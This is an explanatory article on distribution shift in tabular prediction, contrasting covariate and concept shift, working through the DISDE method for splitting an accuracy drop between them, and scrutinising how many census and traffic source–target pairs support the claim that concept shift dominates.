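# Concept shift as the main source of accuracy loss in distribution-shift benchmarks

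## Covariate shift, concept shift and the claim

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It is common because people train models in one place or year and use them in another, and it usually reduces accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a commercial sepsis-risk model, used in hundreds of US hospitals, that outside researchers found to perform substantially worse than its vendor had claimed.

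Distribution shift can change the mix of cases, which is covariate shift, or the outcomes of cases that look the same in the records, which is concept shift. Studies published since 2023, using census and traffic records, attribute most of the lost accuracy to concept shift, while much of the research on robust models had assumed covariate shift.

### One model in two places

A standard test case comes from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which builds a set of prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. In the income task, a model predicts the label Y, which is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The input X consists of the person's age, education, occupation, hours worked per week, marital status, place of birth and a few other survey items. The task leaves out people who did not work or who earned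 less than $100. Each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico has its own version of the task, so a researcher can train a model on one and test it on another.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 20,000 Californians and tested it on Californians and Puerto Ricans. California is the source, whose records have distribution P, and Puerto Rico is the target, whose records have distribution Q. The classifier was right 81.4 percent of the time on Californians and 71.8 percent on Puerto Ricans, a drop of 9.6 percentage points, though the caption of the chart showing these results gives the drop as 10.3.

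Accuracy is a special case of a more general quantity. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. The simplest, 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Writing E_P and E_Q for averages over the source and the target, the accuracy drop is

E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

with 0–1 loss. The drop can be negative. Ding and colleagues found that a model moved from one state to another could lose or gain accuracy, with no obvious way to tell in advance.

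### The two factors

A distribution over records gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Any such joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X).

P(X) describes how common each kind of person is, such as 45-year-old married teachers with a master's degree. P(Y|X) describes how the label varies among people with the same recorded input, here the fraction of those teachers who earn more than $50,000. Q splits in the same way into Q(X) and Q(Y|X).

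In covariate shift, or X-shift, the distribution of the inputs X (which statisticians call covariates) changes, but the distribution of Y given X does not: P(X) ≠ Q(X) but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). In concept shift, or Y|X-shift, the distribution of Y given X changes: P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X).

D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, gives everyday examples of covariate shift and concept shift. In the first, a program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. This is covariate shift because the pictures change but what counts as a cat or a dog does not. The example of concept shift is the name for soft drinks, which varies across the United States, so the same drink gets a different label depending on where the speaker lives.

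An invented example shows how each shift affects accuracy. Suppose the survey recorded only whether a person has a college degree. In the source, half the people have a degree. Of those with a degree, 70 percent earn more than $50,000, compared with 10 percent of those without. Rule A predicts "above" for everyone with a degree and "below" for everyone else. Rule B predicts "below" for everyone.

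| | People with a degree | Of these, above $50,000 | Accuracy of rule A | Accuracy of rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Target, covariate shift | 80% | 70% | 74% | 42% |
| Target, concept shift | 50% | 40% | 65% | 75% |

In the covariate-shift row, the relation between degrees and income has not changed, but rule A loses 6 points because there are now more graduates, who were always harder to predict. Covariate shift can also reduce accuracy by bringing in cases that the training data barely covered. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model Validation* (2026) describes how a credit scorecard that was sound when a bank built it can get worse just because new applicants come from a thinly sampled region of the inputs. In the concept-shift row, the population is unchanged, and rule A loses 15 points because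 a degree no longer predicts income as it did.

Older definitions of concept shift were stricter. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) required P(X) to stay fixed while P(Y|X) changed. They mentioned the case where both change mainly for completeness, saying that it was rarer and that they considered it impossible to solve. The later studies drop the requirement. Cai and colleagues start from the premise that real shifts combine both kinds. For example, California and Puerto Rico differ both in who lives there and in what a person with a given record earns. The practical problem is then to determine how much of the accuracy loss each kind of shift caused.

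Label shift is a change in how common each label is while the inputs within each label keep their distribution, as when a disease becomes more widespread but its symptoms stay the same. Concept drift is a term from research on data streams, where records arrive one after another. In its narrow sense, it means concept shift over time, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025), on models that track what students know, uses it this way. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, applies the term to any change over time in the joint distribution, including covariate shift. It calls covariate shift "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y|X) "actual" drift, while *CaDrift* (2026), on generating artificial data streams, calls them "virtual" and "real" drift. A paper that reports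 concept drift may therefore have found only covariate shift.

### What the claim is

The claim is that, in large collections of real tabular source–target pairs, researchers who divide the accuracy drop between covariate shift and concept shift attribute most of it to concept shift. A source–target pair is one training domain matched with one test domain, such as California and Puerto Rico. Tabular data are records with named columns, as in a spreadsheet.

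The claim goes back to Liu and colleagues, who used five datasets: income, change of address and public health insurance from the census survey, plus road accidents and taxi rides. Their main count covers 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,650 pairs on the three census tasks, matching every state and Puerto Rico with every other, and again found mainly concept shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a retitled version of the first study, extended by 2025 to eight datasets and 172 pairs. The evidence covers many pairs but is otherwise rather narrow, because the two studies share two authors, the census data, and a method called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition), which compares a model's losses on inputs common in both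 places.

The word "attribute" matters in the claim because any share of the drop is an estimate specific to one model. In these studies that model is usually XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. The word "tabular" matters because Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images, which people usually label by looking at the same picture the model gets.

Both versions of the first study use the word "prevalent" in their abstracts. "Concept shift is prevalent" could mean any of three different things.

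The claim could mean that concept shift is common, in the sense that P(Y|X) and Q(Y|X) differ in many pairs. That is probably true but not very informative, since with enough data one could expect to find some difference between almost any two states.

The claim could also mean that concept shift is large, in that the two conditional distributions are far apart. But a large shift does not always reduce accuracy. In the invented example, if the share of graduates earning above $50,000 rose from 70 to 95 percent, the relation would change a great deal, but rule A's accuracy would rise to 92.5 percent.

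Finally, the claim could mean that concept shift accounts for most of a given model's loss of accuracy. Whether this is true depends on the model as well as the shift, since the same concept shift in the table lowers rule A's accuracy by 15 points and raises rule B's by 15. In this sense, the claim is also about concept shift's share of the loss rather than the size of its effect. If accuracy falls by one point, all of it because of concept shift, the share is 100 percent. If accuracy falls by 20 points, 8 of them because of concept shift, the share is only 40 percent, although concept shift lowered accuracy by eight times as much.

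The claim is about a model's loss. Liu and colleagues counted the pairs in which DISDE attributes more than half of the drop to concept shift, and "most prevalent" is a loose summary of that count. When Cai and colleagues present their method, they clearly distinguish detecting that a distribution has changed from measuring how the change affected performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) likewise splits the joint distribution and the average loss separately.

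### Why it matters which shift it is

Under covariate shift, the best prediction for a person with a given record is the same in the source and the target. In principle, a single model can therefore serve both, if it is flexible enough and has training data from every region of the inputs that matters. Rule A is the best rule in both the source and the covariate-shifted target. It is less accurate in the target, but no other rule using the same input would do better there.

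Under concept shift this can fail. In the last row of the table, the best rule for the target is B, which is 20 points worse than A in the source, so any single rule loses accuracy in one of the two places. Zeng and colleagues use an older theoretical bound on target error that has a separate term for this conflict, the lowest combined error that any single model can reach on source and target. For the concept shift in the table, that minimum is 55 points (rule A, with 20 in the source and 35 in the target), which is 10 points more than the combined error of 45 from using the best rule in each place.

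This conflict does not always arise. If the share of graduates earning above $50,000 had fallen only to 60 percent, rule A's accuracy would have dropped to 75 percent, but it would still have been the best rule available. Concept shift would have accounted for the entire loss, and retraining on the same input would have recovered none of it.

The two shifts also differ in what a modeller can learn without labels. Covariate shift can be detected from the inputs alone. The standard correction weights each training case by Q(X)/P(X), which requires no target labels but does require every kind of target case to have some chance of appearing in the source. D2L gives an extreme example of concept shift, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, so someone with only unlabelled pictures could not detect the change.

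More source data may not help either. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) showed this in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. In a linear model, covariate shift leaves the coefficient vector β unchanged, and concept shift replaces it with another, β̃. Let κ be the length of β̃ divided by that of β, and θ the angle between them. For independent inputs of equal variance, and a penalty tuned for the source, the error from getting the relation wrong is κ²‖β‖² with no training data and (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖² with an unlimited amount, so source data help only if κ cos θ is greater than ½. For example, if a single coefficient is 1 in the source and 0.4 in the target, a model that has learned the source perfectly is off by 0.6, while an untrained model that assumes no effect is off by 0.4.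 The setting is idealized, but they saw the same pattern in experiments with small image-classification tasks.

Much of the earlier work started from covariate shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012 called probably the most studied type of shift. Methods that align the input distributions of two domains, or reweight one to resemble the other, rely on P(Y|X) staying roughly fixed. Liu and colleagues argue that the existing benchmarks were also biased toward covariate shift. They checked five popular tabular comparisons between demographic groups, training on the largest group (white men, in one dataset) and testing on the smallest (non-white women). Relative regret, the percentage by which the transferred model's error exceeds that of the best model for the target, was small in all five. They read this as a sign that the relation between inputs and labels largely carries over between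 the groups. That reading is a little generous, since regret can be zero under a real concept shift, as with the fall to 60 percent described above. Still, the low regret means that doing well on the target in these comparisons seldom requires a different model.

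## How an accuracy drop is divided between the two shifts

DISDE, a method Cai and colleagues published in *Operations Research*, estimates how much of an accuracy drop comes from each kind of shift, which relative regret does not show. It takes one trained model and labelled records from one source–target pair, and produces three numbers that add up to the drop.

### Comparing the two places on the same inputs

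The starting point is the model's conditional risk, which is its expected loss on cases with a given input x. It has one value under the source and another under the target:

R_P(x) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

R_Q(x) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

With 0–1 loss, R_P(x) is the model's error rate among source cases with input x. Suppose x describes 45-year-old married teachers with a master's degree, and the model misclassifies 20 percent of them in California and 35 percent in Puerto Rico. Because these teachers all have the same recorded input, the model makes the same prediction for all of them. The extra 15 points can therefore only come from a difference in what the teachers earn, which is concept shift.

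The overall error is the conditional risk averaged over all inputs, which is E_P[R_P(X)] in the source and E_Q[R_Q(X)] in the target. Between the two, both the mix of inputs (from P to Q) and the risk at each input (from R_P to R_Q) change. Separating their effects requires changing them one at a time.

The simplest way to divide the drop is to replace source inputs with target inputs while keeping the source risk, and then replace the source risk with the target risk. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* starts from this standard split. The intermediate quantity, E_Q[R_P(X)], is the source risk averaged over target inputs, and it is hard to estimate when the source has little or no data on some of those inputs. For example, if the source contains nobody over 25, its records can't be used to estimate how often the model would be wrong about 60-year-olds there. With only a few people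 that age, the estimate depends on those few.

Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two risks only on inputs that are reasonably common in both places. They define a hypothetical population, the shared distribution S, whose density is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Here p and q are the densities of the inputs in the source and the target (or their frequencies, if the inputs are discrete), and ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the total is 1. Before scaling, s(x) is zero wherever p or q is zero, and elsewhere it lies between half the smaller density and the whole of it. An input with a frequency of 0.10 in both the source and the target gets 0.05, while an input with 0.10 in the source and 0.001 in the target gets just under 0.001. If the source and the target have the same input distribution, S is that distribution. S does not exist if they have no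 inputs in common, and the method then does not apply.

Other formulas have similar properties, and Cai and colleagues got broadly similar results with most of those they tried.

### The three terms

With S in place, one can get from the source error to the target error in three steps, changing only one thing at each:

E_P[R_P(X)] → E_S[R_P(X)] → E_S[R_Q(X)] → E_Q[R_Q(X)].

The accuracy drop is the sum of the three changes:

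E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)] =

(E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]) *covariate shift, P→S*

\+ (E_S[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_P(X)]) *concept shift*

\+ (E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)]) *covariate shift, S→Q*

This sum telescopes because each of the two middle averages is added once and subtracted once. The terms would add up to the drop for any S, so this is not evidence that the division is sensible.

The P→S covariate term measures how much the error changes when source inputs are replaced with shared inputs and the source risk for each input stays fixed. It is positive when the model already gets the cases common to the source and target wrong more often than average in the source. The source has plenty of examples of these cases, so retraining on the same data with more weight on them may fix the problem.

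The concept-shift term keeps the input distribution fixed at S and replaces the source risk with the target risk. Reweighting source records helps little with this term. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for an unrecorded variable that could explain the difference and adding it to the data, which can cost less than collecting enough labelled target records to fit a new model.

The S→Q covariate term measures the change in average risk from shared inputs to target inputs, with the target risk at each input held fixed. It is positive when the model does badly on target cases that were rare or missing in the source. The usual fix is to collect data on such cases.

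The concept-shift term is a net figure. If the share of high earners falls by ten points among every kind of person, the model's error rate rises by ten points for people it predicts to be high earners and falls by ten points for everyone else. If each group made up half of S, the concept-shift term would be zero, even though the relation had changed for everybody.

To get a single percentage, Liu and colleagues add the two covariate terms together and divide the concept-shift term by the whole drop:

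concept-shift share = E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] / (E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]).

Any of the terms can be negative, so concept shift's share of the drop can be below 0 or above 100 percent. If concept shift lowers accuracy by ten points and covariate shift raises it by two, the drop is eight points and concept shift's share is 125 percent. The share is also unstable when the drop is small, because a slight change in the drop then changes the share a lot.

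### A worked example

Suppose the input has only two values, a and b. Most source cases are a and most target cases are b. The model is equally accurate on a in the source and the target, but less accurate on b in the target than in the source.

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the source | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Frequency in the target | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Error rate in the source | 0.10 | 0.30 |
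| Error rate in the target | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For both a and b, p(x)q(x) is 0.16 and p(x) + q(x) is 1. The two inputs therefore get equal weight, and S is (0.5, 0.5). The four averages are:

E_P[R_P(X)] = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14

E_S[R_P(X)] = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

E_S[R_Q(X)] = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30

E_Q[R_Q(X)] = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.42

The error rate rises by 0.28. P→S covariate shift accounts for 0.06 of this, concept shift for 0.10, and S→Q covariate shift for 0.12. The concept-shift share is 0.10/0.28, or 36 percent.

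The S→Q covariate term depends partly on the concept shift. It arises because b is more common in the target than in S, and the target error rate on b is so high partly because the relation changed. If the error rate on b had stayed at 0.30, the S→Q term would have been 0.06 instead of 0.12. DISDE counts the full 0.12 as covariate shift, whereas the standard two-step split, which compares the risks over target inputs, would assign half of it to concept shift.

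### Estimating the terms from data

In real data, the source error and the target error are simple averages of the model's losses. The two averages over S are harder, because S is hypothetical and nobody can draw a sample from it. Cai and colleagues instead reweight the real records so that they resemble a sample from S:

E_S[R_P(X)] = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) · s(X)/p(X)]

E_S[R_Q(X)] = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y) · s(X)/q(X)]

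From the definition of S, the weight s(x)/p(x) on a source record is proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and the weight s(x)/q(x) on a target record is proportional to p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The ratio q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) is the probability that a record with input x came from the target when source and target records are mixed in equal numbers. A classifier can estimate that probability directly, so the modeller does not have to estimate two densities over a dozen or more columns.

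The modeller pools the source and target inputs, labels each record 0 for source or 1 for target, and trains a domain classifier to predict the label. The classifier's output for input x is π(x). A record gets more weight the more it looks like records from the other domain.

The pool rarely contains equal numbers from the two places, so the weights need a correction. With α for the fraction of pooled records that come from the target, they are

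w_P(x) = π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]

w_Q(x) = (1 − π(x)) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))].

The estimate of E_S[R_P(X)] is the weighted average loss on source records, which is the sum of each loss times its weight w_P, divided by the sum of the weights. The same calculation on target records, with weights w_Q, gives the estimate of E_S[R_Q(X)].

The two-input example shows that these weights reproduce S. Suppose the source has 1,000 records, 800 with input a and 200 with input b. The target has 250 records, 50 with input a and 200 with input b, so it supplies a fifth of the pool and α is 0.2. Of the 850 records with input a, 50 come from the target, so an accurate classifier gives π(a) = 1/17. Of the 400 records with input b, 200 come from the target, so π(b) = 1/2.

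| | Records | Errors | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, a | 800 | 80 | 0.25 | 200 | 20 |
| Source, b | 200 | 60 | 1 | 200 | 60 |
| Target, a | 50 | 5 | 4 | 200 | 20 |
| Target, b | 200 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 |

After weighting, a and b each make up half of the source and half of the target, as they do in S. The weighted error rates are 80/400 = 0.20 in the source and 120/400 = 0.30 in the target, which match the exact values. Without the correction for α, b would make up 68 percent of both weighted samples. The two samples would still be comparable, but the concept-shift share would depend on how many records were collected from the source and from the target.

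The domain classifier needs only inputs, but computing the losses requires labels from both the source and the target. Measuring the accuracy drop requires labelled target records anyway. With unlabelled target records, one could still estimate the P→S covariate term, which uses only source losses, but not the other two terms.

The losses also have to come from records that the model did not see in training. Otherwise overfitting, which makes a model look better on its training data than it is, would appear as part of the drop. The domain classifier also has to be applied to records it was not trained on, so Cai and colleagues use cross-fitting. They split the records into a few parts and compute the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the others. *WhyShift*, the software package that accompanies the study by Liu and colleagues, includes a function that runs the whole procedure,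 with XGBoost as the default domain classifier.

The split depends heavily on the quality of this classifier. If the classifier has learned nothing and gives every record the same probability, all source records get equal weight, and so do all target records. The two averages over S are then the plain source error and the plain target error, so both covariate terms are zero and the concept-shift share is 100 percent, whatever the true split. A classifier that misses only some of the differences between the two places still leaves some differences in inputs between the weighted samples. The concept-shift term then includes the effect of those differences, which can inflate the share or, less often, reduce it.

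Cai and colleagues recommend borrowing checks from causal inference, where researchers use a similar probability, the propensity score, to compare treated and untreated patients. One check is whether the weighted source and target inputs look alike (balance). Another is whether about 70 percent of the records with π(x) near 0.7 come from the target (calibration). The average of π(x) should also be close to the fraction of target records in the pool. The function in *WhyShift* can draw a calibration curve.

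If a classifier identifies the origin of almost every record correctly and with high confidence, the two places may share few inputs, and the averages over S then depend on a few heavily weighted records. A column that names the dataset would have this effect, so X must not include it.

The method compares only two distributions at a time, and it works only for losses that are averages over records, which excludes measures such as accuracy on the worst-served group. X can be features from inside a neural network instead of the raw columns, as when Cai and colleagues applied the method to satellite images.

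### Confidence intervals

The three terms are estimated from samples, so they have sampling error. Cai and colleagues prove a central limit theorem showing that, with enough data, the error in each estimate approximately follows a normal distribution. Its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The normal approximation justifies the usual 95 percent interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

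The final estimates still improve at the faster rate even if the domain classifier's error shrinks only at about the rate n^(−1/4). The main conditions are that the inputs overlap, meaning π(x) stays away from 0 and 1, and that the functions involved are reasonably smooth.

The proof covers only kernel smoothers, which predict by averaging over nearby records. The smoother must also follow the data slightly more closely than is best for prediction alone, and Cai and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the amount of smoothing automatically. Their experiments on census data instead use random forests, which average many decision trees. They cite similar results in the statistical literature for other estimators, so the theorem is a good reason to expect the intervals to work for random forests, but it doesn't quite guarantee that they will.

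In practice, the standard errors come from resampling. The half-sample bootstrap, which the theory covers, repeatedly draws half of the data, recomputes the terms and records how much they vary. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws a full-sized sample with replacement, is simpler. Cai and colleagues only conjecture that it is valid, but they found it gave similar standard errors and recommend it for routine use.

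None of these intervals accounts for systematic error in the domain classifier. If the classifier cannot represent the difference between the two places, more data will narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

### Tests with a known type of shift

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 census records, with a random forest that predicts whether a person is employed. They designed three shifts so that they knew in advance which kind should account for most of the accuracy drop.

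The first test used a model trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland, with education left out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so leaving it out creates a concept shift.

The other two tests involve covariate shift only. The target is the general population, and the source is either people aged 25 and under or a sample in which they are overrepresented. Age is one of the inputs, and all the records come from the same population, so the relation between inputs and employment is the same in source and target, which makes the true concept-shift term zero.

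The table gives the estimates in percentage points of accuracy, with standard errors from the ordinary bootstrap in parentheses. The last two columns follow from the other three.

| Source → target | Covariate, P→S | Concept | Covariate, S→Q | Drop | Concept-shift share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, without education | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) | 8.4 | 75% |
| Only people aged 25 and under → everyone | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) | 17.4 | 0% |
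| Too many people aged 25 and under → everyone | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) | 7.5 | 4% |

In all three tests, the largest share of the drop was attributed to the expected kind of shift. In the West Virginia test, accuracy fell from a little under 70 percent to 61 percent in Maryland, and most of the drop was attributed to concept shift. When Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent. This fits the diagnosis, but education would probably help predict employment even without any shift, so the nine-point gain doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy was lost because the variable was missing.

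West Virginia and Maryland are real states, so nobody can say whether concept shift's true share of the drop is 75 percent. The states also differ in who lives there, and perhaps in other unrecorded ways, so the method was right to attribute some of the drop to covariate shift. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95 percent interval for the concept-shift term runs from 4.4 to 8.2 points, or from about half of the drop to nearly all of it.

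The test with only young people in the source gave an almost perfect answer, but it was an easy test. S then consists of people aged 25 and under, so the concept-shift term compares two samples of the same young people and should be close to zero. The test with too many young people is harder, because both samples include all ages and the classifier has to balance them. The concept-shift estimate of 0.3 points is again close to zero, but with a standard error of 1.0, concept shift could still account for more than a quarter of the accuracy drop.

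Liu and colleagues ran a similar check with the income task and XGBoost. They used only Californians, took 80 percent of the source from people aged 25 or younger, and reversed the proportions in the target. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and DISDE attributed none of the drop to concept shift.

The method does well at not reporting concept shift where there is none. But these three covariate shifts all changed the mix of only one recorded variable, age. Two states can differ in many columns at once, which makes the domain classifier's task harder, and if it misses some of those differences, the method can overstate concept shift. None of the tests combines the two kinds of shift in known amounts, so there is less evidence that the share is accurate when both are present, as they usually are in the census comparisons.

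The tests also included the suggested repairs. For the model trained only on young people, the large S→Q term suggested collecting data on older people. Fitting a model with such data raised accuracy on the general population from 66 to 73 percent. For the model trained on too many young people, the P→S term was larger, which Cai and colleagues took as a sign that reweighting might be enough. Reweighting raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

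The second diagnosis is less clear than the result makes it look. The S→Q term was still more than twice the P→S term, so a modeller who acted on the largest number would have collected new data. Reweighting old data reached 80 percent while new data reached only 73, which is odd because the target was the general population both times. The two covariate terms are probably best used as a rough guide to which repair to try first.

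### Harder cases and worse predictions

Even a model trained on data from all ages was about ten points less accurate on the general population than the original model had been on young people. Most people aged 25 and under are still in school, which makes their employment easier to predict than that of older adults. DISDE counts the loss from this difference as covariate shift, along with errors that a better model could avoid.

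To separate the two, Cai and colleagues offer a regret-based version of the method. They train one comparison model on the source and another on the target, and subtract the comparison model's risk from that of the model under study. They then measure how this difference, instead of the loss, changes over the same steps from P to S to Q.

Their example uses a model trained on the whole population. The source is people aged 25 and under, and the target is people aged 18 and over, so S is roughly people aged 18 to 25. Employment is hard to predict at these ages because only some people are still in school, and much easier to predict for children, few of whom work. The model is therefore less accurate on S than on either the source or the target. The P→S covariate term is a loss of accuracy and the S→Q covariate term is a gain, so they partly cancel when added together, as in the concept-shift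 share.

Unlike the accuracy loss, regret rises at both covariate steps. Between S and the target, the model becomes more accurate but falls further behind the comparison model, because the cases get easier faster than its predictions improve. The comparison models were forests with deeper trees than the model under study, so some of this gap is due to tree depth rather than training data.

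## The studies that count which shift dominates

The tests with a known type of shift covered only a few pairs. Finding out which shift is usually dominant requires many real pairs, where nobody knows in advance which shift dominates. Liu and colleagues made the first large count and published it with a benchmark, also called *WhyShift*.

### Five datasets and their pairs

The five census and traffic datasets differ in what the model predicts and which cases they cover.

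| Dataset | What the model predicts | Inputs | Cases covered | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 9 | People over 16 who worked and earned at least $100 | US states and Puerto Rico |
| Mobility | Whether a person lived at the same address a year earlier | 21 | People aged 18 to 35 | US states and Puerto Rico |
| Public coverage | Whether a person has public health insurance | 18 | People under 65 with an income below $30,000 | US states and Puerto Rico; also 2010, 2014, 2017 and 2021 |
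| Taxi | Whether a ride takes more than 30 minutes | 7 | Taxi rides | New York City, Bogotá, Mexico City and Quito |
| US Accident | Whether an accident causes a long delay | 47 | Road accidents | 14 US states |

Liu and colleagues call one source with all its possible targets a setting. Income with California as the source, for example, is a setting with 50 targets. The benchmark has 22 settings, and the main part of the study uses seven of them. Most compare places, but a few compare years, such as one that trains on New York's public-coverage records from 2010 and tests on the state's records from later years.

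For each pair, they drew 20,000 source records for training, another 20,000 for validation and 20,000 target records for testing. For the traffic data, they drew 8,000. When a source had too few records, such as Mississippi with 5,318 in the mobility task, they trained on 80 percent of them and validated on the rest. They then tried 200 versions of XGBoost with different settings, such as tree depth, and kept the one that was most accurate on the validation records. They used DISDE to divide that model's accuracy drop between the two shifts.

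The abstract also mentions more than 86,000 model configurations. These come from a comparison of 22 training methods and do not affect the count, which uses one XGBoost model per pair.

### Seven pairs chosen to differ

Liu and colleagues illustrate their results with one pair from each of the seven settings. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the drop and the share. All figures except the share are in percentage points.

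| Source → target | Accuracy drop | Concept-shift share | Due to concept shift | Due to covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Mobility, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Public coverage, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| US Accident, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
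| Public coverage in New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Income in California, younger → older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 11.2 |

Five of the seven pairs have a share above one half, but this doesn't show how common such pairs are. Liu and colleagues picked the targets to cover a wide range of concept shift, and they constructed the last pair, the age shift, themselves.

Concept shift accounts for a smaller share of the accuracy loss in Oregon than in Puerto Rico, but it lowers accuracy by more points in Oregon. Covariate shift alone lowers accuracy by 8.6 points in Oregon, slightly more than the total loss from both shifts between Mississippi and Hawaii.

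The raw income records are consistent with the Puerto Rico result. If people are divided by sex and by whether they are white, each of the four groups makes up nearly the same fraction of the records in California and Puerto Rico, with differences of about three percentage points at most. But 41 percent of the Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11 percent of the Puerto Ricans. This comparison can't replace the decomposition, because it covers only two of the nine inputs, and the decomposition also has to balance education, occupation and the others.

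The taxi result is harder to check because Liu and colleagues describe the seven inputs only as location and time features. If these included map coordinates, no ride in New York would have the same input as a ride in Bogotá, so there would be no shared distribution on which to compare them. The inputs are presumably relative measures such as trip length, in which case the comparison makes sense.

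The drops are a little uncertain. An appendix gives average accuracies for ten XGBoost models in each setting, which imply drops of 13.5 points instead of 16.1 for the taxi pair and 7.4 instead of 6.4 for New York between 2010 and 2017. Differences of a point or two matter little for the examples, but they can affect whether a pair passes a filter based on the size of the drop.

### How many pairs the percentages describe

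The main count includes only pairs with a drop of more than eight points. Liu and colleagues report 169 such pairs in both their introduction and their results, but their figures for concept shift don't agree. In the introduction, they call it the main cause in 80 percent of the pairs. In the results, they attribute over half of the drop to concept shift in 87.2 percent of the pairs, and over 60 percent of the drop in 70.2 percent.

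The appendix shows that 169 is the number of pairs before the eight-point filter. It is the total number of targets in the six settings with natural shifts: 50 each for income, mobility and public coverage, 13 for accidents, 3 for taxis and 3 for later years. The total includes New York between 2010 and 2017, which lost only 6.4 points. The appendix gives 87.2 and 70.2 percent for the pairs that remain after the filter, but not how many there are.

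The percentages cannot be shares of 169 pairs. The higher one falls between 147 pairs (87.0 percent) and 148 pairs (87.6 percent), and 70.2 percent also falls between two whole numbers of pairs. Among group sizes up to 169, only 47, 94 and 141 give both percentages after rounding.

Of these, 47 is the most likely, based on another appendix table that counts drops of more than five points. The table shows 92 pairs with such drops in the five natural settings other than accidents, and accidents can add at most 13. At most 105 pairs therefore lost more than five points, so 141 cannot have lost more than eight. The number could be 94 only if nearly every pair that lost more than five points also lost more than eight.

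Probably 47 pairs passed the filter, of which 41 had a concept-shift share over one half and 33 had a share over 60 percent. Liu and colleagues do not state these counts, which are inferred from rounded figures. If they are right, the best-known percentages describe fewer than a third of the 169 pairs, and in the other 122, accuracy fell by eight points or less, or rose.

A majority of 41 out of 47 pairs is still large. Eight of those 41 would have shares between 50 and 60 percent, so a modest error could put them below one half. Even if all eight were really below one half, concept shift would dominate in 33 of the 47 pairs, or 70 percent.

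The 80 percent in the introduction may come from the table of drops over five points, which covers all 22 settings. In that table, the pairs with a share over one half add up to 280 out of 350, or exactly 80 percent. The match could be a coincidence, and one row of the table contains an error, but this source would explain why the introduction and the results differ.

The introduction's version of the figure has nevertheless been influential. Namkoong, who co-authored the study, gives it twice in the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. He attributes it to 169 pairs with significant losses of accuracy on one slide, and to 169 pairs, without mentioning a filter, on another. Zeng and colleagues more accurately describe the 169 as the pairs the original study examined.

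### Results for each dataset

The table of drops over five points uses a lower threshold than the main count, but it is more informative because it separates the settings. The results below are grouped by dataset.

| Comparison | Sources | Pairs tested | Drops over 5 points | Concept-shift share over one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 4 | 200 | 69 | 67 (97%) |
| Mobility, between states | 4 | 200 | 99 | 84 (85%) |
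| Public coverage, between states | 4 | 200 | 115 | 104 (90%) |
| Taxi, between cities | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| US Accident, between states | 3 | 39 | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Public coverage, between years | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
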